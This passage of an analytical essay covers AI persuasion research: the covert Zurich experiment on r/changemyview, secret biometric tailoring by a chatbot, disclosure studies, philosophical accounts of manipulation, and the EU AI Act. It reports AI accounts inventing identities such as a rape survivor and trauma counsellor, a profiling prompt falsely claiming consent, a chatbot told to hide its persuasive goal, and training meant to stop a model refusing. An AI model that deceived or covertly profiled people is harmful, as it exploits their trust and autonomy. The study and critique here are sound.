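The extra false claims can't explain much of the models' success. Llama's share of misleading pitches rose by 0.3 percentage points. Even if each of those extra pitches had gone from an even chance of winning to a certain win, they would account for less than 0.2 points of the 5.9-point gain. In the political experiments with real people, false claims didn't make models more persuasive either. The false claims seem to be a by-product of livelier and more specific writing, so a company that checked for them could probably remove them without losing many sales.

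People also preferred the product descriptions Llama wrote after training, choosing them over the old ones in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost the same rate as in the simulation. Most simulated audiences have matched real people less closely, but this test covered one model and one task and involved no purchases.

Training a model to persuade doesn't always make it more persuasive to people. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B on 835 Americans, who read texts on ten political issues. The researchers had first trained the model on conspiracy websites to stop it refusing requests. Further training on persuasive arguments increased its effect on readers' attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations. A final stage, similar to approval training, trained it to prefer the more successful of two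 arguments for the same claim. This added almost nothing (0.03).

That result may be specific to this experiment. GPT-4's texts did no better than a neutral text here, but GPT-4 has changed opinions in several larger studies, so the test may not have been very sensitive. The last stage of training also used pairs of arguments with no information about the people who had rated them, so it could teach the model what works on readers in general but not whom to target. Williams and colleagues point out that feedback from a chatbot's own users is different, because the model has some information about the person giving the rating.

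## Tailoring without consent: the Reddit experiment and hidden sensing

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who did not know they were talking to a program. The researchers' AI accounts posed as ordinary members of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. Members post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies that change their mind. The forum's rules ban undisclosed AI.

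### How the accounts worked

The researchers' unpublished draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three conditions. A program randomly assigned each suitable new post to one of them:

- In the generic condition, language models saw only the post.
- In the tailored condition, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The models writing the reply were given these guesses.
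- In the community-style condition, the replies came from a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had earned deltas in the past.

In each condition, the system wrote 16 replies and a model picked the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content. The comments were posted after a delay of between ten minutes and three hours, presumably to make the accounts look human.

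Sources differ on the number of comments. The Decoder, a technology news site, gives 1,783. *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025, *Washington Post*) reports the moderators' figure of about 1,700. The archive the moderators later released contains 1,532. The researchers started with 34 accounts, but within two weeks Reddit had hidden the posts of 21 of them from other users.

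The draft covers replies to 1,061 posts. The researchers left out posts that were later deleted, which reduced the sample to 478.

| Source of the reply | Replies that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, tailored | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| AI, community style | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human members | 2.7% | 2–3% |

### Why the success rates are hard to interpret

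The tailored replies earned deltas at a rate only 1.2 percentage points higher than the generic ones, or roughly two more deltas if the three conditions were about the same size. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in rates is about −7 to +10 percentage points, so the experiment can't show whether tailoring helped, harmed or did nothing.

The gap between AI and human replies is far too large to be chance, but it has several possible explanations. The AI posted the best of 16 attempts, whereas the human figure includes every direct reply. When the researchers compared the AI with individual members, the tailored replies still did better than 98% of the forum's most experienced persuaders. However, the researchers also dropped more than half of the posts. If people were more likely to delete a post after an argument they lost or found annoying, this could have raised or lowered the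 rates. According to *We can't tell if we're being persuaded*, an article in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit, the study also had no controls for bots, trolls or the forum's reward system. A delta is a public courtesy as well as a report of a changed mind, and nobody checked whether the new opinions lasted.

The AI also invented identities, posing on different accounts as someone who had been a victim of statutory rape at 15, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to classify the 1,532 archived comments and found a first-person claim to some identity in 42.9%. A human member without such experience would have had to argue without it or lie too, so some of the AI's advantage may come from invented testimony. The archive doesn't record which condition each comment belonged to, so outsiders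 can't compare the success of comments with and without such claims.

Jaidka and Ahmed also report that 46.1% of the comments targeted an identity. This category is very broad, and their examples include passing references to teenagers and to American tourists, so the figure doesn't mean that the AI used a profile in nearly half of its comments.

### Whether the experiment was justified

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum's members on 26 April. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced legal demands.

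The researchers argued in their defence that the question was important to society, that malicious groups could use the same methods, and that earlier studies had tested paid volunteers in artificial settings. The moderators replied in the CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025) that the experiment demonstrated nothing new, because OpenAI had already studied its models' persuasiveness using a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on anyone who hadn't agreed. This is only a partial answer, since an old discussion can't show whether a new argument would have changed the mind of the person who started it. But an experiment has social value only if it can answer its question. As Dominique Sprumont, who heads a Swiss research ethics commission, put it in Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, "Bad science is bad ethics". With 478 posts, the Reddit experiment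 could reliably detect a benefit from tailoring only if it was about 12 percentage points or more.

The researchers also argued that asking for consent would have spoiled the test, because people behave differently when they know someone may be trying to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues found a compromise in their experiments comparing AI with expert persuaders. They obtained informed consent from everyone but did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. This doesn't fully meet the objection, because participants still knew they were in a study, but it shows that researchers can hide the most important fact without hiding the whole experiment.

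Ethics committees sometimes waive consent, and in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst lists the conditions she would check. The study must carry no more risk than daily life, no other method can answer the question, and the knowledge must be valuable enough to justify the study. Researchers must also tell participants as soon as possible afterwards and let them withdraw their data. Research within a community also needs permission from whoever is responsible for it, just as a study in a school needs the school's permission. Even if the researchers were right that individual consent was impractical, they could have asked the moderators. The moderators say they would have refused, but that is not a good reason for not asking them.

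The researchers' third defence was that a human had checked every comment for harm. But the comments that passed included the false account of rape and an accusation that members of a religious group had caused hundreds of deaths. The reviewers apparently didn't count a false identity as harmful. The university's ethics commission initially agreed that the risks were minimal, and the researchers noted that their accounts posted only about 10 to 15 of the forum's 7,000 daily comments. Hurst thinks the AI's pose as a trauma therapist would probably have prevented the study from being classed as low-risk, though she adds that she might not have foreseen it.

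Nobody has shown that a particular member suffered lasting harm, but the damage to the forum is easier to identify. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asks whether people will still trust that they aren't debating bots, and whether the forum can work without that trust. According to a statement in the AI Incident Database, the experiment also wronged the groups that the AI impersonated.

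Members of r/changemyview ask strangers to change their minds, so they do consent to hearing arguments. But a story from personal experience is persuasive because it is supposed to be evidence that the event happened, and the researchers knew that it hadn't. The invented stories are objectionable because they were lies, even if, as a defender might say, anonymous strangers often lie. This objection doesn't depend on defining manipulation as hidden influence, as some philosophers do.

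The profiling is a separate issue, because someone who mentions their town in a public post on a hobby forum hasn't agreed to let a stranger combine this with their age, ethnicity and politics. Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo that she was concerned about possible violations of the law. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the instructions to the profiling model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent, and told it not to worry about ethics or privacy. The researchers therefore knew that consent mattered, or at least that the model might refuse the task without it. The profiling was the most intrusive part of the experiment, but it added little, since the tailored replies did hardly better than the generic ones.

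The members had no way to refuse any of this. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, told Ho that high social value can justify deception in research, but that respect for people and their autonomy depends on informed consent. On balance, the objections outweigh the defence. A covert test of honest, generic arguments, with the moderators' permission and a prompt explanation afterwards, would have answered most of the same question and been much easier to defend.

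### Who was responsible

The university's ethics committee had reviewed the plan in April 2024 and called it exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice was not binding. The draft nevertheless says the committee approved the study. The moderators say that the committee reviewed a plan for values-based arguments, and that the researchers switched to personalised arguments without consulting it again.

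After the moderators complained, the university formally warned the lead researcher but said that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. It later told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that the researchers were responsible. The committee promised stricter reviews and said it would consult online communities in advance. The researchers apologised and decided not to publish.

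### A chatbot that reads the body

The Reddit accounts tailored their replies to what people had written. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu et al., 2026) tested a chatbot that adapted to signals people can't easily control. The 24 participants wore a virtual reality headset with built-in sensors for heart rate and pupil size. Each had four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion they held on a subject such as education or social media.

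In two of the conversations, the model received figures showing how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied during the latest exchange, along with their resting averages. Its instructions were to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and never mention the signals. In the other two, it had neither the figures nor these instructions. Participants wore the same headset throughout, so they couldn't tell the difference. They learned about the sensing halfway through, after one conversation of each kind.

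While the sensing was secret, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with sensing and 2.33 without it. Across all four conversations, sensing moved their opinions an extra 0.57 points towards the chatbot's position on a 7-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07). Opinions moved towards the chatbot in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without.

These are large effects for such a small change, and a study of 24 people can easily exaggerate them. The study also can't show that the model read anyone's emotions correctly. With sensing on, the chatbot made more statements and asked fewer questions (about 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% with sensing off). A more assertive chatbot might be more persuasive regardless of the listener's heart activity. Researchers could test this by giving the model another participant's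 signals.

After participants learned about the sensing, its advantage in the persuasiveness ratings fell from 1.42 points to 0.33, which was not significant. Its effect on their opinions did not clearly change. Disclosure may have made people less impressed by the chatbot without reducing its influence on them. However, the conversations with disclosure always came last, so fatigue or familiarity could also explain the lower ratings. One participant knew about the sensing but "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it".

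Wei and colleagues also withheld information, but their participants had agreed to be in a study, could stop at any time and received a full explanation at the end.

### What disclosure changes

Telling people that an AI wrote a message does little to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o about one of four little-discussed policies. The messages raised support by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. Messages labelled as AI-written raised support by 0.1 points more than unlabelled ones and 1.0 point less than those attributed to a human expert, and neither difference was statistically significant.

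Telling people what the AI is trying to do works much better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a July 2026 experiment in which 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with a chatbot instructed to persuade them and hide this goal. One group saw no disclosure, a second saw a prominent AI label, and a third saw the label and a card quoting the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for.

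| Disclosure | Change in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The label probably failed because it told people nothing new. In every group, 98 to 99% knew they had talked to an AI. The card made people argue back more and see the conversation as more manipulative, but it did not make them significantly angrier. It revealed the goal, the method and the instruction to hide the goal together, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. Half of the effect remained even though participants had read what the chatbot was going to do.

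Advertisements matched to personality kept their advantage even when the tailoring was disclosed, both in Carrella and colleagues' test of pop-up warnings and in Matz and colleagues' test of labels. A warning about a chatbot's motives may be more useful. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people who received a strong warning that the model was politically biased rated it 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive. Telling people that a message was written for someone like them may even sound like a recommendation, whereas telling them that it is meant to change their vote gives them a reason to be careful.

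An AI label could backfire by making replies more persuasive if people would otherwise think they were talking to a person. In *From People to Prompts*, Geoff Tomaino (2026) describes experiments conducted with S. Jung in which participants discussed questions such as whether morning or evening is better for exercise. A language model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was a person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. Participants in pilot studies thought an AI had no real opinions or only fixed ones, so they saw little point in trying to change its mind.

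This may not apply to beliefs that people care about more. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that conversations with an AI also reduce these beliefs when people think it is human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) concludes that chatbots succeed despite being recognised as AI, not because of it. Conceding a point about exercise is easy, but giving up a conspiracy theory may mean admitting to having been wrong for years. The British experiment also suggests that people will argue with an AI once they know it is trying to persuade them.

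Disclosure can also let people leave. These experiments could not measure that benefit because their participants had agreed to read or talk, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required at least two rounds of conversation before anyone could move on. European law has required chatbots to identify themselves as AI since August 2026. On r/changemyview, even that label would probably have made a large difference, because many members would have ignored the accounts and the moderators would have removed them.

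## When tailoring a nudge is manipulation

In the British experiment, people who had read a chatbot's instructions saw the conversation as more manipulative. Philosophers disagree about what "manipulative" means. They usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which offers reasons a person can assess, and from coercion, which uses force or threats. But much influence is neither rational persuasion nor coercion, and nudges chosen to fit someone's personality are among the harder cases to classify.

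Suppose, as an invented example, that a planner wants a farmer to leave a strip of land wild. The farmer distrusts new methods and has a particular objection, which is that weeds will spread from the strip into the crop. The planner could send any of four messages:

- **Costs:** an accurate account of what the strip would cost, including lost crops and extra weeding.
- **Neighbours:** a true report that six of the nine nearest farms have planted strips. The planner sends it because a profile suggests that this farmer tends to copy neighbours.
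- **Trial:** an offer to pay for one small strip for one season. The planner has no answer to the objection about weeds but expects that a farmer who has started will carry on out of habit.
- **Invention:** a description of a successful neighbour who doesn't exist.

### Five accounts of manipulation

The most familiar account is that manipulation bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would be a clear case if it worked as people imagine, because it would change what people buy without their thinking about it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that most everyday manipulation doesn't work this way. A guilt trip needs its target to think about it. Taken literally, the account doesn't cover any of the planner's messages, even the one with the invented neighbour, where the farmer would be reasoning sensibly from a false premise.

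A looser version includes influence that subverts reasoning, for instance by frightening people or exploiting a bias. In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) offers a counterexample. Someone plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. To win your trust, they spend those months giving you sensible advice and sound arguments, but they have to leave the country before they can tell the lie. You reasoned well throughout and had good grounds for your trust, yet Gorin argues that they were manipulating you. One could reply that they were only preparing to manipulate you. Still, the example shows that a manipulator can use good arguments when they happen to work.

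The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is a kind of trickery in which the manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the proper standard. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that hardly matters. For Noggle, the standards that count are the manipulator's own. Inventing the neighbour is plainly trickery. So is the trial, because the planner wants the farmer to lose sight of an objection that the planner can't answer. The report about neighbours is trickery only if the planner expects the farmer to give it more weight than it deserves.

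Pressure is a problem for this account. A teenager can nag a parent into buying a new phone without causing any false belief or misplaced emotion. Noggle argued in 2025 that pressure also works by causing a mistake, because the parent acts against their own better judgement. But a parent who buys the phone to get some peace may have judged correctly that peace is worth the price.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally and covertly affects a decision by exploiting a vulnerability in how the person decides. The influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by thinking about what affected the decision. One of the paper's examples is a cue that other people have already chosen something, which exploits the tendency to conform. The planner's report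 about neighbours fits this definition if the farmer can see the fact but has no way of knowing that it was selected using a profile.

However, some manipulation is open. In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk (2021) discusses a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill in which a father keeps telling his adult daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. The tactic is obvious, but she feels guilty and cancels the trip. Susser and colleagues suspect that such cases are usually failed attempts to hide the tactic, but this one works without being hidden. Klenk also objects that if manipulation requires the target not to notice, whether the planner has manipulated the farmer depends on how alert the farmer is. That would make it too easy for governments to educate the targets and leave the senders alone.

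Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation, which makes manipulation a matter of degree. The message "Six of your nine neighbours have planted strips" invites little thought. The planner could invite more by adding which farms they are, what soil they have and whether weeds spread.

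Sunstein himself raises a difficulty with this definition. Some judgements, such as finding a food appealing, are rightly automatic. A friend who uses vivid pictures to put someone off a food may be manipulating them, even though the choice did not call for deliberation.

On Klenk's own account, whether something is manipulation depends on why the sender chose the method. People manipulate when they want someone to do, think or feel something and don't care whether their method shows that person any reasons for it. Klenk first called this carelessness but now, in *Rethinking Manipulation*, prefers "indifference", because "careless" suggested laziness and many manipulators plan thoroughly.

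We can apply this test by asking whether the planner would have sent the same message even if it gave the farmer no reason to plant a strip. For the report about neighbours, the answer is probably yes, because the planner chose it for its effect on this farmer. Even the true account of costs would be manipulative if the planner had sent it only because it got the best response.

This definition seems too broad. It covers a parent who gets a small child into a coat by making a game of it, and much ordinary selling. Klenk accepts that it covers such cases and replies that manipulation isn't always wrong. That is consistent, but then calling a message manipulative no longer settles whether anyone should object to it.

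| Account | Costs | Neighbours | Trial | Invention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason, taken literally | No | No | No | No |
| Trickery | No | If it gets too much weight | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden influence | No | Yes, if the farmer can't tell why it came | Yes, if the farmer can't tell its purpose | Yes |
| Too little reflection | No | Partly | Partly | Mainly a lie |
| Indifference to reasons | Only if chosen purely for effect | Yes, if chosen purely for effect | Yes | Yes |

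The choice of definition matters least for the invented neighbour, because anyone who hesitates to call it manipulation can still object to it as a lie. It matters most for the true report about neighbours, where Noggle would ask how much weight the planner expects the report to get, Susser and colleagues would ask what the farmer can notice, and Klenk would ask why the planner picked it. In *Manipulation*, Sunstein doubts that any single definition will cover every case, and the true report illustrates why.

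### Programs without intentions

Most of these accounts assume a manipulator with aims. An evolutionary search has no aims, and the person who runs it may never read the winning message. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several possible responses. We could say that manipulation doesn't require intention, that programs can't manipulate, or that they do so only in a looser sense. We could also attribute the manipulation to designers who took too little care to prevent it. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, a post on a Cardiff University blog, explains a system's influence by what the system optimises for.

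ECHO-MIMIC scores a message only by how closely the farmer's decisions match the planner's target. A message that gives an excellent reason scores the same as one that gives no reason if both lead to the same decision. The search is therefore indifferent to reasons in Klenk's sense, although the people who built it may care about them a great deal.

Responsibility is easier to assign than intention. Nobody told the chatbots trained on users' approval to exploit gullible people, but the people who trained them chose approval as the reward. Anyone who chooses a score that leaves out honesty and the recipient's interests can foresee that optimising for it will sometimes come at the expense of both.

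### The argument against tailoring

The argument that tailoring is disrespectful has three premises:

1. The sender chooses an appeal because it works on this person, not because it is a good reason.
2. Choosing an appeal in this way treats the person's psychology as a lever.
3. Treating someone's psychology as a lever fails to respect their judgement.

The image of a lever comes from the philosopher Claudia Mills, who wrote in 1995 that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers".

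The first premise is true of any system that selects messages only by whether people comply, but not of all tailoring. Some facts about people affect what they have reason to do. A student who takes long showers has more reason than others to follow a tip about shortening them, and a farmer on heavy clay needs different advice from one on sand. Other facts, such as a tendency to copy neighbours, affect only how people can be influenced. Personality can do either. An extravert may have more reason than others to go to a music festival, but a lively advertisement gives them no more reason than anyone else to buy a phone.

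The second premise is doubtful if the sender checks the reasons first. Suppose the planner discards every message that is false, misleading or irrelevant to this farm, then sends whichever of the rest is most likely to persuade the farmer. Psychology still affects the choice, but only among messages that the planner could defend openly to the farmer. The premise is much more convincing without this check.

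The third premise needs an explanation of what the disrespect is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Massimo Renzo argues that a manipulator uses a person's own ability to act for reasons to serve the manipulator's ends. Sarah Buss, another philosopher, argued in 2005 that the duty not to manipulate people has little to do with autonomy. In her view, manipulated people still make their own choices, and manipulation is a common and often harmless part of life, including courtship. The farmer does still choose, but someone else has decided which considerations the farmer will notice, without regard to whether they are the important ones.

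Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation always does some harm, even when it is well meant. They imagine someone who has struggled with a bad habit for years and finds one day that it is gone. The person would be pleased, but also confused and suspicious about the cause. A large enough benefit could outweigh this harm, so Susser and colleagues don't conclude that manipulation is always wrong. The third premise is most plausible when read this way.

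### Teachers, doctors and unavoidable choices

Good teachers and doctors constantly tailor what they say, and defenders of tailored nudges can point to this. A teacher may use football to explain probability to a pupil who likes football, but the teacher wants the pupil to understand, and a pupil who understands can still disagree. When a system is scored on compliance, disagreement is recorded as a failure.

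Gorin's two medical cases show how much depends on the purpose of a nudge. In one, a 90-year-old patient wants a treatment her doctor has already decided not to provide, because it would do more good for someone else. To avoid saying so, the doctor tells her that 10% of patients don't survive the treatment, instead of saying that 90% do, and she turns it down. In the other, a doctor uses the same framing effect to help a severely depressed patient make a choice that fits her considered judgement but is difficult for her because of her illness.

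Gorin thinks the second case is also manipulation, but not wrong, because the patient can't respond properly to reasons at the time and has reason, by her own standards, to make the choice. The same is rarely true of a farmer nudged by a planner, since distrust of new methods isn't an illness that stops the farmer responding to reasons, and the planner sets the target.

Another defence is that every message must be framed somehow, so a doctor who has to mention either survival or death first may as well choose the order that helps. But the need for some framing doesn't justify choosing one for its effect on compliance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the analogy of a man on a crowded underground train who is going to a job interview. He can't avoid bumping into people, but this doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for the job out of the door. A planner could instead choose the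 version that farmers understand best, or give the figures both ways.

The best reply is that a tailored reason may still be a good one. If six of nine neighbours have planted strips, that is some evidence that strips are practical, and a farmer who plants one on that evidence has acted sensibly whatever the planner's motives were. This largely answers the objection to a single true message, but not to everything the planner sends. Suppose two of the six have since ploughed up their strips. A search that rewards compliance will keep the fact about planting and drop the one about ploughing, so the farmer could receive a dozen true statements and still be misled about how practical strips are.

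So the argument succeeds against selecting messages by compliance alone, but not against tailoring in general. It also means the sender has to show a benefit that an honest generic message couldn't provide. This will often be hard, because tailoring added little or nothing in most of the trials that included a good generic message.

### When to accept a refusal

ECHO-MIMIC's score counts every refusal as error, but people refuse for different reasons, and these call for different responses.

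A considered refusal is based on a judgement about the proposal. The farmer may know that weeds took over a similar strip ten years ago, or that the field floods. The planner should answer the objection or accept it, both out of respect and because the farmer may be right. A planner whose messages wear down such refusals will also fail to learn that the plan has a flaw.

The offer of a trial could be a good answer to the farmer's objection. If weeds from a strip would reach the crop within a season, a one-season trial tests what the farmer is worried about. But if they take three years, the trial is bound to look successful and tells the farmer nothing about that risk. The wording could be identical in both cases, so a reviewer would have to know how fast the weeds spread to judge whether the offer is misleading.

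Distrust can also be a judgement, but about the sender. A farmer who remembers a government withdrawing a promised subsidy has a reason to doubt the next promise. A guaranteed contract would address that reason, whereas a warmer tone would only distract from it. An indifferent farmer, by contrast, may simply not have thought about the subject, so a reminder isn't disrespectful. If the farmer is irritated at being pushed, the planner should stop.

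Sometimes a person's resistance is an obstacle they want to overcome. Sunstein mentions a smoker who desperately wants to quit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is now tempted to go back. A friend who manipulates her into keeping to her decision supports a choice she made herself, but it would be better to help her without manipulation if possible. Renzo holds that the friend still imposes an end on her, that of achieving her goal.

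In both examples, the person already wants the goal. A profile can't show that, because it predicts what someone will respond to, not what they would approve of. A sender allowed to act on guesses about what people "really" want could justify overriding almost any refusal. It is safer to treat resistance as an obstacle only when the person has said it is one, as the farmer might by signing up for a scheme and asking for reminders.

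A planner can respect a refusal and still pursue the goal. A farmer who refuses to contribute to a shared habitat may be leaving the burden to others, who can reasonably complain. The planner can argue openly, pay farmers or ask the government for a rule. Susser and colleagues note that coercion, like rational persuasion, is usually done openly. A farmer can appeal against a rule or vote against the people who made it, but can't do either about an influence that nobody has announced.

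### Private messages and shared costs

The legal scholar Karen Yeung introduced the term "hypernudge" in 2017 for nudges that use large amounts of data and change as more data about the person comes in. An ordinary nudge, such as placing fruit at eye level, is fixed and the same for every customer. Susser and colleagues, who draw on Yeung's work, describe digital services that rearrange choices for each user in real time and can send a notification when it is most likely to tempt them.

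The trials of tailored wording give little reason to think hypernudges are irresistible. The more serious worry is that refusing one doesn't end the process. In ECHO-MIMIC's plan for real use, farmers' responses replace the simulated ones, so the search uses each refusal to write the next message. It is hard to avoid messages that keep adapting until one succeeds, and a standard nudge is supposed to be easy to avoid.

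Tailored messages are also private. Farmers can discuss a claim on a poster, and a journalist can check it. But when a planner sends each farm a different message, nobody sees enough of them to notice that one farmer was told that strips are profitable and another that they are a sacrifice for the community. Susser and colleagues argue that personalisation in general replaces shared experiences with individual ones and so makes collective decisions harder.

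This privacy would make unfair treatment easier to hide. In the ECHO-MIMIC simulations, the best results came from socially minded farmers who received messages with little or no money attached and profit-minded farmers who were offered payment. A planner who wanted to create habitat as cheaply as possible would therefore pay the profit-minded farmers and tell the socially minded ones about their neighbours. Two farmers could plant identical strips, and only the one who cared less about the community would be paid. This resembles personalised pricing, which Susser and colleagues list among the risks of personalisation.

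Even without payments, the costs can fall on whoever is easiest to persuade. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hectare of habitat costs its owner $500 a year and is worth $150 a year to each of five neighbouring farms because it attracts pollinating insects. The plan asks each farm for two hectares of habitat.

| Farms that join | Yearly result for each farm that joins | Yearly result for each farm that refuses |
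|---|---|---|
| 5 | +$500 | – |
| 4 | +$200 | +$1,200 |
| 3 | −$100 | +$900 |
| 2 | −$400 | +$600 |

Every farmer gains if all of them join. But if the messages persuade only three, those three end up worse off than if the planner had done nothing, while the two who refused gain $900 each. The average gain is still $300 per farm, so reporting only the average would make the scheme look like a success. A planner could avoid this by having the agreements take effect only if at least four farms join.

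It also matters who chose the target and whether the farmers had any say. A farmer can argue with the reasons in a message, but the planner entered the target as a set of numbers before the first message went out. If the farmers agreed to it at a public meeting, a tailored message reminds them of something they helped to decide, but if a company or an official set it alone, the same message is a way to recruit them for somebody else's project. Even an honest message is harder to defend when people had no chance to dispute the target, though a good target doesn't excuse a deceptive message.

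### Testing the safeguards

Under one possible rule, **publicity**, senders may use only messages and methods they would be willing to make public. Inventing a neighbour clearly breaks this rule. The planner could comfortably publish the true costs, but might hesitate to write, "We told you about your neighbours because we profiled you as someone who copies them."

Publishing the method won't necessarily weaken its effect, since tailored advertisements kept their advantage after warnings. It also wouldn't stop open manipulation, such as the father's guilt trip. The main benefit of publishing is that other people can compare the messages. To make this possible, a planner would have to publish every version, with the type of person who received it and any payment offered, and remove details that could identify individual farmers.

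**Consent.** Sunstein says consent is a central question for people who object to manipulation because it is disrespectful. A smoker who tells an app to use whatever works has agreed to the goal and the methods, whereas someone who accepts a long privacy notice has agreed to very little. Yeung considers such notices insufficient, and Susser and colleagues add that people would need to know who is trying to influence them, how and why. Consent also has to come first and be obtained without manipulation, because many ethicists hold that manipulated consent isn't valid. A planner could ask farmers, before any profiling, whether they want messages tailored to their personality. Many would probably refuse, which would be useful to know.

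**Easy refusal.** A farmer should be able to stop the messages with a single reply. The system must then leave the farmer alone, and must not treat the refusal as an error to correct in the next generation of messages. This protects people who notice the pressure, but not a farmer who believes the invented neighbour is real and sees no reason to object.

**A welfare term.** A simple version of ECHO-MIMIC's score that took account of the farmer's welfare would be

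Score = A − λL

where A is the accuracy with which the farmer's decisions match the target, L is the farmer's yearly loss in thousands of dollars, and λ (lambda) sets how much that loss matters. Suppose one message reaches an accuracy of 0.85 but costs the farmer $600, and another reaches 0.75 and costs $100. With λ at 0.1, the first wins by 0.79 to 0.74. With λ at 0.3, the second wins by 0.72 to 0.67. The order changes at 0.2. No calculation can say which value is right, because λ expresses how much harm to a farmer the planner will accept for a given amount of habitat. The planner could also set a firm limit and reject any message that leaves farmers worse off than refusing would.

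Adding a welfare term to the score reduces harm but not disrespect. If planting the strip would raise the farmer's income, a message that persuades the farmer by citing an invented neighbour would score very well. A welfare term also needs a measure of welfare, and modelled profit leaves out things a farmer may care about, such as free time or the look of the land. Checks for truth and relevance therefore have to come before the scoring, so that the search cannot select a lie.

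None of these safeguards tests whether the farmer would approve of how the planner influenced the decision. Sunstein writes that the mark of manipulation is often "a justified sense of ex post betrayal", and Susser and colleagues say that people who discover they were manipulated feel played. A planner could check for this reaction before any work begins. Someone would take a sample of the farmers who had agreed, tell them how the system chose their message and what the message left out, and let them change their minds. If many withdrew, the planner would drop the message.

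This would be slow, and some farmers would stand by a decision only because they had already made it. But it would give evidence about the messages philosophers disagree on. We can guess how farmers would react to an accurate account of costs or an invented neighbour. It is much harder to guess how they would feel if a program picked a true report for them because they tend to copy their neighbours, but a planner could find out by asking them.

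## What law and company rules forbid

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some AI manipulation, but only if it causes or is likely to cause serious harm. Regulators therefore have to assess how much harm the influence does, which most philosophical definitions of manipulation leave out.

### The two bans in Article 5

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act covers harmful methods of influence, and Article 5(1)(b) covers the exploitation of vulnerable people. The main guide to both is the European Commission's February 2025 *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

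Both bans apply to anyone who sells, launches or uses an AI system. To show a breach of Article 5(1)(a), a regulator has to establish four more things:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These techniques materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to.
- They do so by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, which leads them to a choice they would not otherwise have made.
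- The choice causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

According to the guidelines, a technique can be "purposefully manipulative" even if no person intended it to manipulate. A system can break the rule by learning manipulation from its training data or from human feedback, as Williams and colleagues' chatbots learned it from simulated users. The same reasoning should apply to an evolutionary search. The ban also covers techniques that people notice but can't resist. However, a system is outside the ban if the manipulation is merely incidental and the provider took suitable precautions.

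The distortion has to be more than a minor influence, but the regulator only has to show that the technique is likely to change someone's decision, not that it did. This matters for nudges, because their effects on individuals are almost impossible to prove. Suppose a message raises compliance from 20% to 22% and puts nobody off. Of every 22 people who comply, 20 would have done so anyway, and nobody can tell which two the message persuaded. Regulators normally consider how the technique would affect an average member of the targeted group. When the manipulation is highly personalised, they can consider its effect on a particular individual instead.

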